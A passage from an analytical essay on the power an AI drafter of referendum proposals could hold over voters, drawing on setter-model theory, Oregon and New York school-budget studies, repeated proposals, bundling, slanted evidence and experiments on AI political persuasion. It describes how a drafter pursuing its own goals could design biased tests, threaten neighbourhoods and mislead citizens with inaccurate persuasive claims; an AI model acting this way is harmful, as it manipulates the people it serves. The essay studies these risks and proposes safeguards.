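Even if the drafter knew everyone's opinion, it could not be sure how a vote would go where voting is voluntary, because it would still have to guess who would vote. Late polls in the 2026 midterms put the Democrats about 9 points ahead nationally, and a week and a half after the election they were on track to win by about 14. Rothschild (2026) reports that this was a bigger miss than in 2016. Morris (2026), who runs a poll himself, attributes most of it to wrong guesses about who would vote. Compulsory voting would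 remove much of this uncertainty, and so make it easier for a drafter with its own goals to find the limit of what citizens will accept.

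## How much real proposers have extracted from voters

American school budgets give some idea of how much human proposers have extracted from voters when they had to guess what voters would accept. If only the school board can propose a budget and it wants to spend more than its voters do, the setter model predicts that it will get a larger budget when the default is worse for voters.

### Oregon's school budgets

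In Oregon, the state constitution fixed the default, the sum a district could spend without a vote. In many districts this was too little to run the schools. A district that lost a vote could hold another. The law limited the number of votes, and the limit varied from year to year but never exceeded eight. Closures were rare, but some districts' schools shut for several months after voters rejected the budget, so residents had reason to take the threat of closure seriously.

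The default varied widely between districts, which makes Oregon a good place to test the model. Portland's was so high that the board usually held no vote. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) review the Oregon research in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* and report that districts without a vote spent more than 99 percent of what the default allowed. The setter model predicts this where the default is higher than the median citizen would like.

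Most of the evidence comes from districts that did vote. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 such districts that set budgets in 1971. They estimated what a typical resident would want to spend, based on household income, the tax cost of an extra dollar per student and the number of schoolchildren per family. They then looked for any further effect of the default.

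The default mattered most where it was too small to keep the schools open. Ladha and colleagues put the threshold for staying open at about $211 per student, counting only the money that voters seemed to know about (they largely overlooked state aid). Districts with defaults just below that threshold proposed to spend 14.3 percent more than districts just above it, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 percent. Romer and colleagues give a figure of about 15 percent for the Oregon research as a whole.

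The 15 percent difference is between two groups of districts that both had a monopoly proposer, so it does not measure how much boards overspent. Boards just above the threshold may also have spent more than their median voter wanted. If they did, the proposal monopoly raised spending by more than 15 percent in districts threatened with closure.

Above the threshold, a default 10 percent higher was associated with a proposal about 2 percent higher. This doesn't fit the simple model, in which a fully informed proposer has to ask for less when the default is higher. The result doesn't refute the theory, which makes no clear prediction when turnout is uncertain, but it does mean that the Oregon evidence for agenda control depends heavily on the threat of closure.

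### Close votes and repeated defeats

A proposer that asks for the most voters will approve should win narrowly in every district, because it asks for more where voters want more school spending. The Oregon votes roughly fit this pattern. The typical first vote was 53.5 percent yes, and earlier research had found that income and other district characteristics did little to predict the result. However, a proposer that offered each district the budget its median voter preferred would also adjust to local tastes, so this pattern is weaker evidence of agenda-setting power than the effect of the default.

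Ladha and colleagues estimate that a proposal $50 per student too high would lower the expected yes vote in an average district from 53.5 percent to 44.6 percent, short of a majority.

Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Of the 42 boards that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 percent.

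Ladha and colleagues also tested whether boards made larger cuts after heavier defeats, as they would if they were learning from the result. They estimated that boards corrected about a fifth of their error, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no correction. With only 42 second votes and 17 third votes, the study could easily have missed some learning.

Rejecting a budget did not reliably get voters a cheaper one, and the boards may also have had good reason not to make cuts. In a Michigan district that Daniel Rubinfeld had studied earlier, voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. Turnout was higher the second time, especially among women with school-age children, who tended to vote yes. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose substantially, which suggests that some people changed their minds as school closure came nearer.

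Later research on Oregon mostly supports the earlier findings. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They concluded that large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

An abrupt change in the election rules allowed Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, to put two further predictions to the test with votes from 1980 to 1983. One was that when residents vote on two budget proposals at once, the second should meet more opposition. The other was that a board allowed to make two proposals should make only one. The state later changed the default itself, which sharply reduced boards' power to threaten voters, as Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The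 twilight of the setter?*

### New York's school budgets

New York's school boards had a weaker threat. If voters rejected a budget, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget that paid for salaries and other ordinary expenses. The schools stayed open, though they might have to drop activities such as sports against other schools.

Romer and colleagues examined 544 school districts outside the cities in the 1975–76 school year. Voters rejected the first proposal in 142 of them. In 22 of those districts, the board went straight to the contingency budget. The other 120 boards tried again, and 65 succeeded. The results varied greatly with district size.

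| Students in district | Districts | Average yes, first vote | Lost first vote | Average yes, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 75 (21%) | 51.4% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 34 (31%) | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 33 (46%) | 48.1% |

Boards in large school districts appear to ask for as much as they can get, while budgets in small districts appear closer to what the median voter wants. Romer and colleagues had expected this difference because voters in a large district tend to know less about the budget and each has less reason to monitor the board. Spending per student was also about 10 percent higher in a district of 10,000 students than in an otherwise similar one of 1,000.

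But large districts also contain people who disagree more, and disagreement alone makes votes closer. Suppose the default is 20 and a public-interest drafter proposes 50, which is what the median citizen wants. If the 101 citizens' preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the proposal gets 66 votes. If they all want something between 40 and 60, the same proposal from the same drafter passes unanimously.

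Romer and colleagues concluded that the effect of size came mainly from this kind of disagreement, although their statistical model fitted best when it also allowed for ambitious boards. They could not measure the default in districts that passed a budget, so they could not check directly whether a worse default had led to higher spending.

Support in second votes was around 50 percent in districts of every size. That is harder to explain unless boards wanted a larger budget than the median voter did, because a board that had simply misjudged the median voter's preference should have been able to correct the mistake and win comfortably. *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* (2004) finds a related pattern in later New York data, where a defeat one year makes another more likely the next.

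Romer and colleagues also simulated stricter rules for passing budgets. In the simulation, requiring 60 percent approval cut spending per student by about 5 percent across the state, and requiring two-thirds cut it by about 9 percent. In one large district, the cuts were 17 and 28 percent. The simulation assumes that boards would respond only by aiming for a bigger yes vote, which may be too simple. A higher threshold would also make it harder for a public-interest drafter to pass a budget that most citizens wanted.

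### Committees that would not be pushed to the limit

These school studies have to infer what voters wanted. Wyckoff (1991) used surveys to measure this more directly in *Testing Bureaucratic Influence on Local School Expenditures*. He compared how Michigan residents said they would respond to changes in cost and state aid with how 205 districts actually spent. The results were consistent with what he calls "incomplete bureaucratic power", in which officials have some influence over spending but cannot force an all-or-nothing choice.

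Laboratory experiments can test this more directly, because the experimenter sets what each participant earns from each outcome and so knows what each of them should want. The theory at issue came from the economist William Niskanen. As Miller and Moe describe it, he argued that government bureaus know the true cost of their services while the legislature does not, and use this advantage to get budgets larger than society needs. Niskanen's bureaus also control the agenda. Like the drafter in the setter model, they pick their favourite of the options that the legislature prefers to the status quo.

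Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, gave one participant a monopoly over what a committee could vote on. The monopoly let that person bargain with the committee but not impose their favourite option. With a default of 20 and a median citizen at 50, a drafter at 90 would therefore have to settle for something short of 80.

Committee members may have refused lopsided offers because they found them unfair, as people often do in the ultimatum game, or as a tactic to get a better offer. Citizens with a veto who reject unfair offers on principle will do so even if no other offer is coming, but holding out as a tactic only makes sense if the proposer might come back with something better.

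People's sense of fairness can also help an agenda setter. In an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), committee members tended to return favours, and chairs who knew this arranged the agenda to exploit it. The chairs profited most when everyone could see how each member had voted, because members could then trade votes. A secret ballot makes such trades much harder, but a drafter that sees results by neighbourhood could still reward those that supported it.

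It is unclear how far any of this applies to a whole city. A committee member who refuses an offer may lose money, while a single voter among 50,000 risks almost nothing by voting no out of anger, because one vote is very unlikely to decide the result. Electorates might therefore reject greedy proposals more readily than committees do. But committee members can threaten to hold out together, which is difficult for thousands of strangers.

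### How an AI drafter would differ

School boards had motives that a language model lacks. Romer and colleagues suggest that the people who control a school district's agenda are likely to include its educators and fairly well-off families with several children in public schools. An AI doesn't draw a salary from the budget or have a career in the town. If it is configured simply to propose what the median citizen wants, the 15 percent gap in Oregon doesn't indicate what it would do.

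But the people who configure the AI, like the transport department in the earlier example, may have the same motives as a school board. A drafter pursuing its own goal might also want to cut spending. It would then gain most from a default far above what the median citizen wants. If the default were 80 and the median citizen wanted 50, the drafter could get the budget down to 20. The school studies provide little evidence about this case because they test whether boards want to spend more.

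Citizens may also react differently to an offer from a machine. If the laboratory committees refused lopsided offers because they resented a greedy person, they might accept the same terms from an AI they believed to be impartial, but if they refused as a tactic, who wrote the offer should make no difference. Researchers could test this by making identical offers to similar groups, telling some that an official wrote the offer and others that an AI did.

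An AI drafter could also be better informed than a school superintendent. In Oregon, about two-thirds of first votes fell between 44 and 62 percent yes, or within 9 percentage points of the midpoint. Some of that spread reflects changes in turnout and differences in boards' aims, but it is close to the 7 to 10 point error of language models that forecast opinion without fresh data. A drafter pursuing its own goals with a recent survey could therefore probably extract more from voters than Oregon's boards did.

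Such a drafter might also learn more from its defeats, which would help citizens if it responded to a no vote by asking for less. But a system trained on the Oregon results could learn to try again with little or no cut. All 42 districts that lost their first vote passed a budget within three more tries, although only ten of them had cut their second proposal by more than 2 percent.

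## Repeated drafts, menus and bundled measures

A school board that loses a budget vote may need weeks to prepare another budget. An AI could write one in minutes, so the number of attempts would depend mainly on how often citizens were willing to vote.

Primo found in *Rethinking Political Bargaining* (2002) that extra attempts make no difference if the drafter knows what the median citizen will accept. Repetition matters when the drafter is unsure what citizens want, or when it can reopen a policy with several parts after citizens have approved it.

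### Asking for less after each defeat

In the earlier example, a drafter at 90 faces a default of 20 and thinks the median citizen is more likely to be at 35 than at 50. With only one vote, it makes the safe offer of 50. With two votes, it can offer 80 first and fall back to 50 if it loses. In Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 paper, a drafter makes declining offers of this kind to voters who treat each vote as if it were the last. Against such voters, a second vote can help the drafter as much as a perfect forecast would, because it gets 80 if the median citizen is at 50, and 50 if the median citizen is at 35.

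Citizens who look ahead are harder to exploit. If the median citizen prefers 50 and expects an offer of 50 next year, they have no reason to accept 80 now. How much more than 50 they will accept depends on how much they mind waiting. If a year's delay takes a tenth off the value of a better policy, they accept up to 53. If it halves the value, they accept up to 65. A drafter that loses nothing by waiting can still take advantage of citizens who can't wait, such as parents whose children's school may close.

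Ronald Coase described a similar problem for a monopolist selling a durable good. Patient buyers wait for the price to fall, so the monopolist competes with its own future offers. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner find a stable pattern of play in which a drafter faces the same problem. The drafter opens with a demanding proposal, then compromises so quickly that a patient veto-holder gets nearly their ideal policy, unless that ideal is extreme.

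### Asking for more after a defeat

Patience doesn't always remove the drafter's advantage, because the drafter can also start with a modest proposal and then become more demanding, which Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call leapfrogging.

Suppose the median citizen is at either 50 or 65, and the drafter, still at 90, assigns a probability of 0.85 to 65. A citizen at 65 would accept 90 if the only alternative were the default of 20. But they would prefer 80 to 90, so they would reject 90 if they expected the drafter to then offer 80 to avoid a veto from a citizen at 50.

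The drafter can avoid this problem by proposing 39 first. A median citizen at 50 accepts, because 39 is only 11 points from their ideal. If delay matters very little to them, a median citizen at 65 would rather wait for 90, which is 25 points from their ideal, than accept 39, which is 26 points away. The drafter learns from the rejection that the median citizen is at 65, so it offers 90 and has no reason ever to offer less. This sequence leaves the drafter 7.65 points from its ideal on average, compared with 10 for its best single offer, 80.

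Leapfrogging helps the more reluctant citizens and hurts the more willing ones. Instead of a budget of 80, a median citizen who prefers 50 gets 39, while one who prefers 65 gets 90. Voting down a modest budget can also lead to a larger one.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner suggest that norms may determine which pattern prevails. If everyone expects the drafter to compromise after a defeat, the drafter may do worse than if it could make only one offer.

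Their results extend to a majority vote if the drafter learns only whether each proposal passed. Real referendums publish the count, which would let an AI learn much more about where the median citizen stands. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, each voter also has only partial information about how good a policy would be. If voters are all equally well informed and at least two must approve, the drafter can in some cases do as well as if it knew everything. A higher approval threshold can even help the drafter, because its fallback proposal must then satisfy more reluctant voters. This makes the fallback smaller, so enthusiastic voters have less to gain by waiting for it.

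### When each result becomes the next default

So far the process has stopped at the first yes vote. The drafter can gain much more if it is allowed to reopen a policy that citizens have just approved, with that policy as the new default.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) identify exactly when a drafter making repeated proposals can reach its favourite policy, or come very close to it, from any initial default. The number of votes must be fixed and large enough, and the decision must be "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except the drafter's favourite, there is another that both the drafter and a majority strictly prefer. The drafter doesn't need to commit to its later proposals in advance.

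Dividing money is manipulable. If any citizen has a share, the drafter can take it and split it between itself and the other citizens, which leaves everyone but that citizen better off.

Suppose three citizens, A, B and C, share 90 million euros, and the drafter wants the money for its own project. There will be three votes. Each citizen cares only about their own final share and votes yes only if they expect to gain at least 1 million by doing so.

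| Stage | A | B | C | Drafter's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial default | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 0 | 31 | 21 | 38 |
| After the second vote | 1 | 0 | 22 | 67 |
| After the third vote | 2 | 1 | 0 | 87 |

Short-sighted citizens would approve these proposals because two of the three gain a million each time, but far-sighted citizens approve them too. In the last vote, A and B each gain a million, so the proposal passes. The first vote would take away all of A's 40 million. If the proposal fails, the drafter can use the two remaining votes to reach the division in the third row, where A gets 1 million and B gets nothing. If it passes, A ends up with 2 million and B with 1 million, so both vote yes. The same reasoning applies to the second vote.

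The citizens keep 3 million only because each yes vote has to bring a gain of at least 1 million. If the payments could be smaller, the drafter could get as close to 90 million as it liked.

A and B would do far better if they could agree to reject everything. But before the last vote, the drafter could offer 31 million to B and 21 million to C, and B would be tempted to break the agreement. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues leave open how much protection voting blocs would provide.

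Requiring more than a simple majority slows the drafter down but doesn't stop it. When the decision is about dividing money, three votes are enough under any rule that requires up to two-thirds approval. A three-quarters rule would take four votes and a 90 percent rule would take ten. Only a rule that gives some individual citizen a veto prevents the result. (The proof assumes that citizens who are indifferent between two outcomes always settle the tie in the same way.)

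A single budget figure isn't manipulable, and neither is a two-dimensional policy if the drafter's ideal lies outside the range of what citizens want. Policies with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable, even when citizens mostly agree with one another and the drafter wants something very different.

### What makes a drafter hold back

The three-citizen example depends on everyone knowing which vote is last. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) finds that being able to reopen a decision indefinitely makes a proposer weaker.

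In their example, three legislators divide 10 indivisible units, and one of them makes all the proposals. The default gives 3 to the proposer, 3 to the second legislator and 4 to the third. If there is only one vote, the proposer takes 7 and gives the third legislator nothing. The second legislator still gets 3, the same as under the default, and so has no reason to object.

If the proposer can reopen the decision, the second legislator has a reason to protect the third. A third legislator who has nothing would not resist a new proposal that gave all 10 units to the proposer, so the second legislator would soon lose everything. To avoid this, the second legislator rejects any division that leaves the third with less than 3. The proposer ends up with 4 units, and the other two, who protect each other out of self-interest, get 3 each.

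Ali, Bernheim and colleagues find that a drafter does at least as well with several votes and a fixed deadline as with one vote, and at least as well with one vote as with no limit on the number of votes. An annual budget has a natural deadline, which puts citizens at a disadvantage. A zoning plan that the drafter can reopen at any time gives neighbourhoods more reason to defend one another. Diermeier and Fong add that a proposer has more power over irreversible decisions, such as signing a treaty, because voters have no later round to worry about.

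*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2017) shows that doubt about who will hold power next can also restrain a drafter, because a more extreme policy now lets an opposed successor move policy further the other way. Suppose the median citizen is at 50 and the drafter, at 90, could pass 80 this year, but new officials may then reconfigure it to aim for 0. If 80 passes and becomes next year's default, the reconfigured drafter could get policy down to 20. If only 60 passes, it could get policy no lower than 40.

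A drafter that expects citizens to become more favourable may also propose less than it could pass now. If it passes 80 this year and the median citizen then moves from 50 to 65, policy will stay at 80. If it passes only 40 this year, it can pass 90 next year. Buisseret and Bernhardt give a British example from 1969, when left-wing Labour MPs who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat a plan to reform it. Their leader, Michael Foot, feared that reform would make the Lords more legitimate and help it last longer.

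But uncertainty can also push a drafter to act faster. A drafter that expects future citizens and drafters to block each other has good reason to take as much as it can now, because whatever passes will probably last. Patience is a more reliable source of moderation in Banks and Duggan's *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, but their legislators don't face one permanent proposer.

### Offering a choice

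An uncertain drafter could put several options on the same ballot instead of proposing them one after another. Kartik and colleagues work out how much choice a self-interested drafter would offer.

Suppose the median citizen's preferred figure could be anywhere from 20 to 90, with the probability highest at the default of 20 and falling steadily to zero at 90. The drafter's best single proposal is about 67, which passes 44 percent of the time, so policy averages 41. If the drafter instead let citizens choose any figure from 20 to 90, for instance by having everyone name a figure and adopting the middle one, policy would average 43. The drafter would do better on average, and the median citizen would get exactly what they want.

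Suppose instead that the chances rise steadily towards 90. Offering only 90 then succeeds three times out of four and gives an average of 72.5, compared with 66.7 for the full range, so the drafter offers no choice. In general, Kartik and colleagues find that the closer the drafter expects citizens' views to be to its own, the less choice it offers them. A drafter that dislikes risk offers more choice.

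A menu may give citizens more options than usual without including the policy the median citizen most wants. In the leapfrogging example, the drafter could replace its two proposals with one ballot offering 39, 90 or the default. A median citizen at 50 would choose 39, and one at 65 would choose 90, but the ballot would include neither 50 nor 65. The menu helps a drafter that is unsure of the median citizen's position, so an AI that could forecast that position accurately would not have this reason to offer one.

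### Joining measures together

The drafter can also bundle a measure that citizens would reject with one they want. Suppose every citizen values new flood defences at 8 and a network of surveillance cameras, which the drafter wants, at −5. Citizens would reject the cameras in a separate vote. But if the drafter refuses to propose flood defences without the cameras, the package is worth 3 to every citizen and passes unanimously.

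Packages can also combine two unpopular measures. Suppose a tram would leave citizen A better off by 6 and B and C worse off by 2 each, while a sports hall would leave B better off by 6 and A and C worse off by 2 each. Separately, each measure would lose by two votes to one. Together, they leave A and B better off by 4 each and C worse off by 4, so the package passes, with a net gain of 4. If the tram and the hall each benefited their supporter by only 3, the package would still pass by two votes to one, but C would lose 4 while A and B gained only 1 each.

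Adding issues also makes a decision more likely to be manipulable. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues point out that a drafter facing a one- or two-dimensional decision can gain by adding another issue, even one on which it already has what it wants. Adding money that the drafter can redistribute has the same effect. In their model, being able to offer this money is enough for the drafter to gain, even if it ends up paying nobody.

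Votes held at different times can work like a package if the drafter rewards support and punishes opposition. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, describe three legislators who unanimously approve a policy that hurts all of them. In one version, the first proposal taxes each legislator's district 30 million euros and gives nothing back. The second, a year later, collects the same tax but returns 30 million to two of the three districts. The drafter lets the legislators know that it will choose those two from the districts whose legislators supported the first proposal.

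If a legislator expects the other two to vote yes, voting no won't stop the first tax and will lose them a two-thirds chance of getting 30 million, so all three vote yes. Even when a single vote could decide the result, the drafter can win by returning 15 million to each district in the first year, if legislators value next year's money as much as this year's. The drafter loses nothing by making the threat, because it needs only two districts in the second vote and any two will do.

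Dahm and Glazer describe a cruder version in Congress, where Senator James Buckley tried in committee to remove 44 public works projects from a bill. The committee members rejected all his amendments and then cut the projects in his own state.

Dahm and Glazer show that even under a secret ballot, the drafter can threaten all the current legislators by favouring newcomers if the first vote isn't unanimous. Rewarding or punishing whole neighbourhoods after a referendum would probably be a weaker threat, because one resident's vote hardly affects a neighbourhood's result. Voters who expect to face the drafter for many years may also be able to resist it together by punishing anyone who gives in.

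### Limits on resubmission and on subject matter

A city could limit how often the drafter may bring back a rejected proposal. If citizens treat each vote as the last, allowing only one vote may help them, because a drafter that thinks the median citizen is probably at 35 then offers 50 straight away instead of trying 80 first. If they look ahead, a limit can hurt them by making the final proposal a true take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* finds cases in which a drafter that is fairly confident of enthusiastic voters would rather be unable to revise its offer. A strict limit could also stop a public-interest drafter from correcting an honest mistake, leaving the city with the default.

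Another rule would allow resubmission only if the new proposal is closer to the default than the rejected one. This would prevent leapfrogging, and in the earlier example the drafter could do no better than propose 80. A median citizen at 65 would gain from the rule, but one at 50 would lose, because leapfrogging would have given them 39. The rule would also stop a public-interest drafter from enlarging a budget that citizens had rejected as too small.

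For proposals that pass, the more useful limit is a ban on reopening them for a fixed period. If A, B and C could vote only once on their 90 million, the drafter would get 38 million instead of 87 million. But the city couldn't correct mistakes until the period ended, unless it allowed emergency exceptions. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues note that a proposer may benefit from creating a crisis, so somebody other than the drafter would need to decide what counts as an emergency.

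A single-subject rule would require the drafter to put flood defences and cameras to separate votes. This would help only if the drafter also had to propose the flood defences, because otherwise it could withhold them. The rule would block the tram and sports hall package whether or not the package did more good than harm. It might also leave the city with a tram but without the fares needed to run it. Courts or officials would have to decide what counts as one subject, and a narrow definition would make ordinary budgets impossible.

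Even a strict single-subject rule would not protect A, B and C, since dividing a budget is one subject. It also would not stop a drafter from using one year's budget to punish neighbourhoods for how they voted on the previous one. Dahm and Glazer's remedy is entitlements, which reduce the drafter's discretion by guaranteeing each recipient a payment however they voted. For example, a city could divide road money by population and road length. But a fixed formula would also prevent a public-interest drafter from sending extra money to the neighbourhood with the worst bridges.

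## When the drafter also informs the voters

The budget a resident wants depends on facts, such as how soon the bridges will need repair. Most residents can't inspect a bridge themselves, so they may have to learn those facts from the drafter, which is seeking their votes.

### Choosing the evidence as well as the offer

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds persuasion to the setter model. In this version, neither side knows at first which policy would suit the veto-holder best. The proposer decides what to investigate, and the veto-holder sees the result before accepting or rejecting the offer.

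This is a case of Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011. The persuader must report the result of a test honestly, but it designs the test and can choose one whose results will tend to favour it. The other side knows how the test works and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.

Suppose the default is 20 and the drafter wants 90. The city's bridges are equally likely to be sound or failing. The median citizen's ideal budget is 15 if the bridges are sound and 65 if they are failing. Kim and colleagues assume in their main model that the harm from a policy grows with the square of its distance from the ideal, so a miss of 20 is four times as bad as a miss of 10. An uncertain citizen then votes as if their ideal were the average of the possible ideals, weighted by probability.

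With no evidence, that average is 40, so the median citizen accepts anything up to 60 and the drafter proposes 60. A full inspection would be worse for the drafter. The drafter could pass 90 if the inspection found failing bridges, but the budget would stay at 20 if it found sound ones, for an average of 55.

The drafter does best with an overcautious inspection that always raises the alarm when the bridges are failing but also raises it a quarter of the time when they are sound. After an alarm, there is an 80 percent chance that the bridges are failing, so the median citizen's average ideal is 55, just high enough for them to accept 90. More false alarms would make citizens trust the inspection less and reject 90, while fewer would make them more convinced than the drafter needs.

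| Evidence | Policy | Average policy | Median citizen's average loss (squared distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 1,025 |
| Drafter's test | 90 after an alarm (62.5% of cases), otherwise 20 | 63.75 | 1,025 |
| Full inspection | 90 if failing (50% of cases), otherwise 20 | 55 | 325 |

Keeping the default whatever the state of the bridges would also give an average loss of 1,025. The drafter's test therefore does not benefit the median citizen, even though every report is honest and every citizen reasons correctly. After one alarm in five, the city spends 90 when the median citizen would have wanted 15.

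Kim and colleagues find that, in their main model, a proposer needs nothing more elaborate than silence or a test with two results. Silence is best if the veto-holder is sure to want a change in the proposer's direction. Evidence becomes useful when the veto-holder might want the opposite, so persuasion adds most to the proposer's power when the two sides seem far apart. A proposer that dislikes risk reveals less. In the bridge example, such a drafter might prefer a certain 60 to a gamble between 20 and 90.

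Even complete information doesn't always help citizens. Full inspection helps in this example because a citizen whose ideal is 65 would accept more than 90, and the drafter doesn't want to go that high. If failing bridges put the median citizen's ideal at 50 instead, the drafter would respond to the inspection by proposing 80, which is as far from 50 as the default is, and would again keep the whole gain.

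The honesty requirement matters too. If the drafter inspected the bridges in private and then announced a result, rational citizens would ignore it, because the drafter would say the bridges were failing whether or not they were. The drafter would go back to proposing 60. Even with a veto, citizens who believed every announcement would approve 90 every time, and the median citizen's average loss would be 3,125, about three times the loss from keeping the default.

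An AI drafter could make its reports more credible by publishing fixed instructions for producing them, which auditors could check. This would protect credulous citizens from invented findings, but it would also give the drafter the credibility it needs to benefit from a slanted test.

### Oregon voters who overlooked state aid

Voters may also misjudge what will happen if they vote no. In Oregon, a school district kept its state aid even if residents rejected its budget. Ladha and colleagues estimated from budgets and votes that residents overlooked about 97 percent of this aid. On average, a rejection would have left a district with about $487 per student, but voters behaved as if it would leave about $264.

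Each dollar of aid led to roughly a dollar of extra spending, with no reduction in local taxes, raising proposed budgets by about 30 percent. Voters' ignorance of the aid probably doesn't account for the full 30 percent, because informed voters might have spent some of the aid on schools anyway. But their ignorance also made the threat of closure more believable. That threat added a further 14 percent to proposals in districts below a certain threshold, and nearly every district would have been above it if voters had counted the aid. The study doesn't show that boards hid the aid, and they could have benefited from the voters' mistake without causing it.

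The same mistake in the running example would defeat the veto's basic guarantee. Suppose the median citizen is at 50 and the default is 40, but citizens think it is 20. They will approve 80, when informed citizens would have approved no more than 60. The median citizen ends up 30 points from their ideal, whereas a no vote would have left them 10 points away. A drafter that writes the ballot's explanation of what happens after a rejection could cause this mistake or leave it uncorrected.

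The committees in Eavey and Miller's experiments could bargain with the person who controlled the agenda. But people can hold out for a better offer only if they can judge how good the current one is, and a drafter that also informs the voters can influence that judgement.

### How far conversational AI moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models, all now old, argued for an assigned position in conversations averaging nine minutes. In the average condition, agreement with that position was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than in a control group. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points in conversation and by about 7 points with a 200-word message, which is closer in form to a ballot summary. A month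 after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so a drafter would not need personal information about each citizen to persuade them.

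Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that an AI combining every feature that increased persuasiveness would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that 29.7 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

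The false claims do not seem to be the reason these models persuade. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that makes more claims runs out of well-supported ones. Whatever the cause, a drafter built to win votes could mislead citizens without anyone instructing it to lie, much as models can learn in training to please their evaluators.

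People in these trials had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to test what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

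The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the survey question on paying $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. Four in ten people in the hidden campaign group never encountered the subject.

A drafter's official chatbot would resemble the open conversation more than the hidden campaign, because citizens would come to it to ask about the proposal. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that may be a closer match. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

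Even modest persuasive effects would help a drafter pursuing its own goal. In the example with 101 citizens and a default of 40, gaining 1 percentage point of support through persuasion would raise the drafter's best offer from 60 to 62, and gaining 15 points would give it the full 90.

A 21-point shift is unlikely in a real referendum, because every voter would need to have the conversation just before voting and hear nothing from the other side. The figure also combines people the chatbot argued into supporting the payment with people it argued out of supporting it, and initial opponents moved only about half as far as initial supporters.

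A chatbot may not be more persuasive than older methods, either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that chatbots outperformed campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues. Campaign videos usually face opposing messages, though, while a drafter that runs the only official information service might not.

### When AI corrects false beliefs

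The same ability can make citizens better informed. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that such conversations can also increase belief. The effect on citizens therefore depends heavily on the model's instructions.

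In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot instructed to inform. They quizzed 1,463 Californians about one of three measures on the November 2024 ballot. Half could consult the state's official voter guide, and half could ask the chatbot, which drew its answers from the guide. On the harder questions, people with the chatbot got 89 percent right, compared with 76 percent for those with the guide, and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

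The advantage depended on being able to use the chatbot. A week later, when neither group could look anything up, both scored about the same. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people said they voted, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

### Giving the explanation to someone else

California already separates writing a measure from explaining it. Citizens' groups proposed the three measures in the trial. The attorney general wrote the official summaries, and the secretary of state published them in the guide with an impartial analysis, arguments from supporters and opponents, and each side's rebuttals.

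A city with an AI drafter could set up an independent office to describe both the proposal and the default. If citizens believed the default was 20 when it was really 40, a correct description would lower the drafter's best offer from 80 to 60. In the bridge example, an office that published a full inspection would cut the median citizen's average loss from 1,025 to 325.

The office would often protect citizens better by publishing its findings after the drafter had fixed its proposal. A drafter that is unsure what citizens will accept may make a safe offer, as it did when the median citizen could be at either 35 or 50. Findings published beforehand could remove that uncertainty and let the drafter ask for as much as citizens would tolerate.

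The order matters here because someone other than the drafter chooses the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' main model, where the proposer chooses it, the proposer does equally well in either order. But making the drafter go first has a drawback, because a public-interest drafter would have to write its plan without seeing the inspection.

Preventing the drafter from making its own case would also have a drawback. With a default of 40, a public-interest drafter that judges 65 best has to settle for 60, even if it prefers 65 because of repair costs that citizens have overlooked. If it could explain those costs, citizens might approve 65. Under California's format, the drafter could submit this argument and its opponents could answer it.

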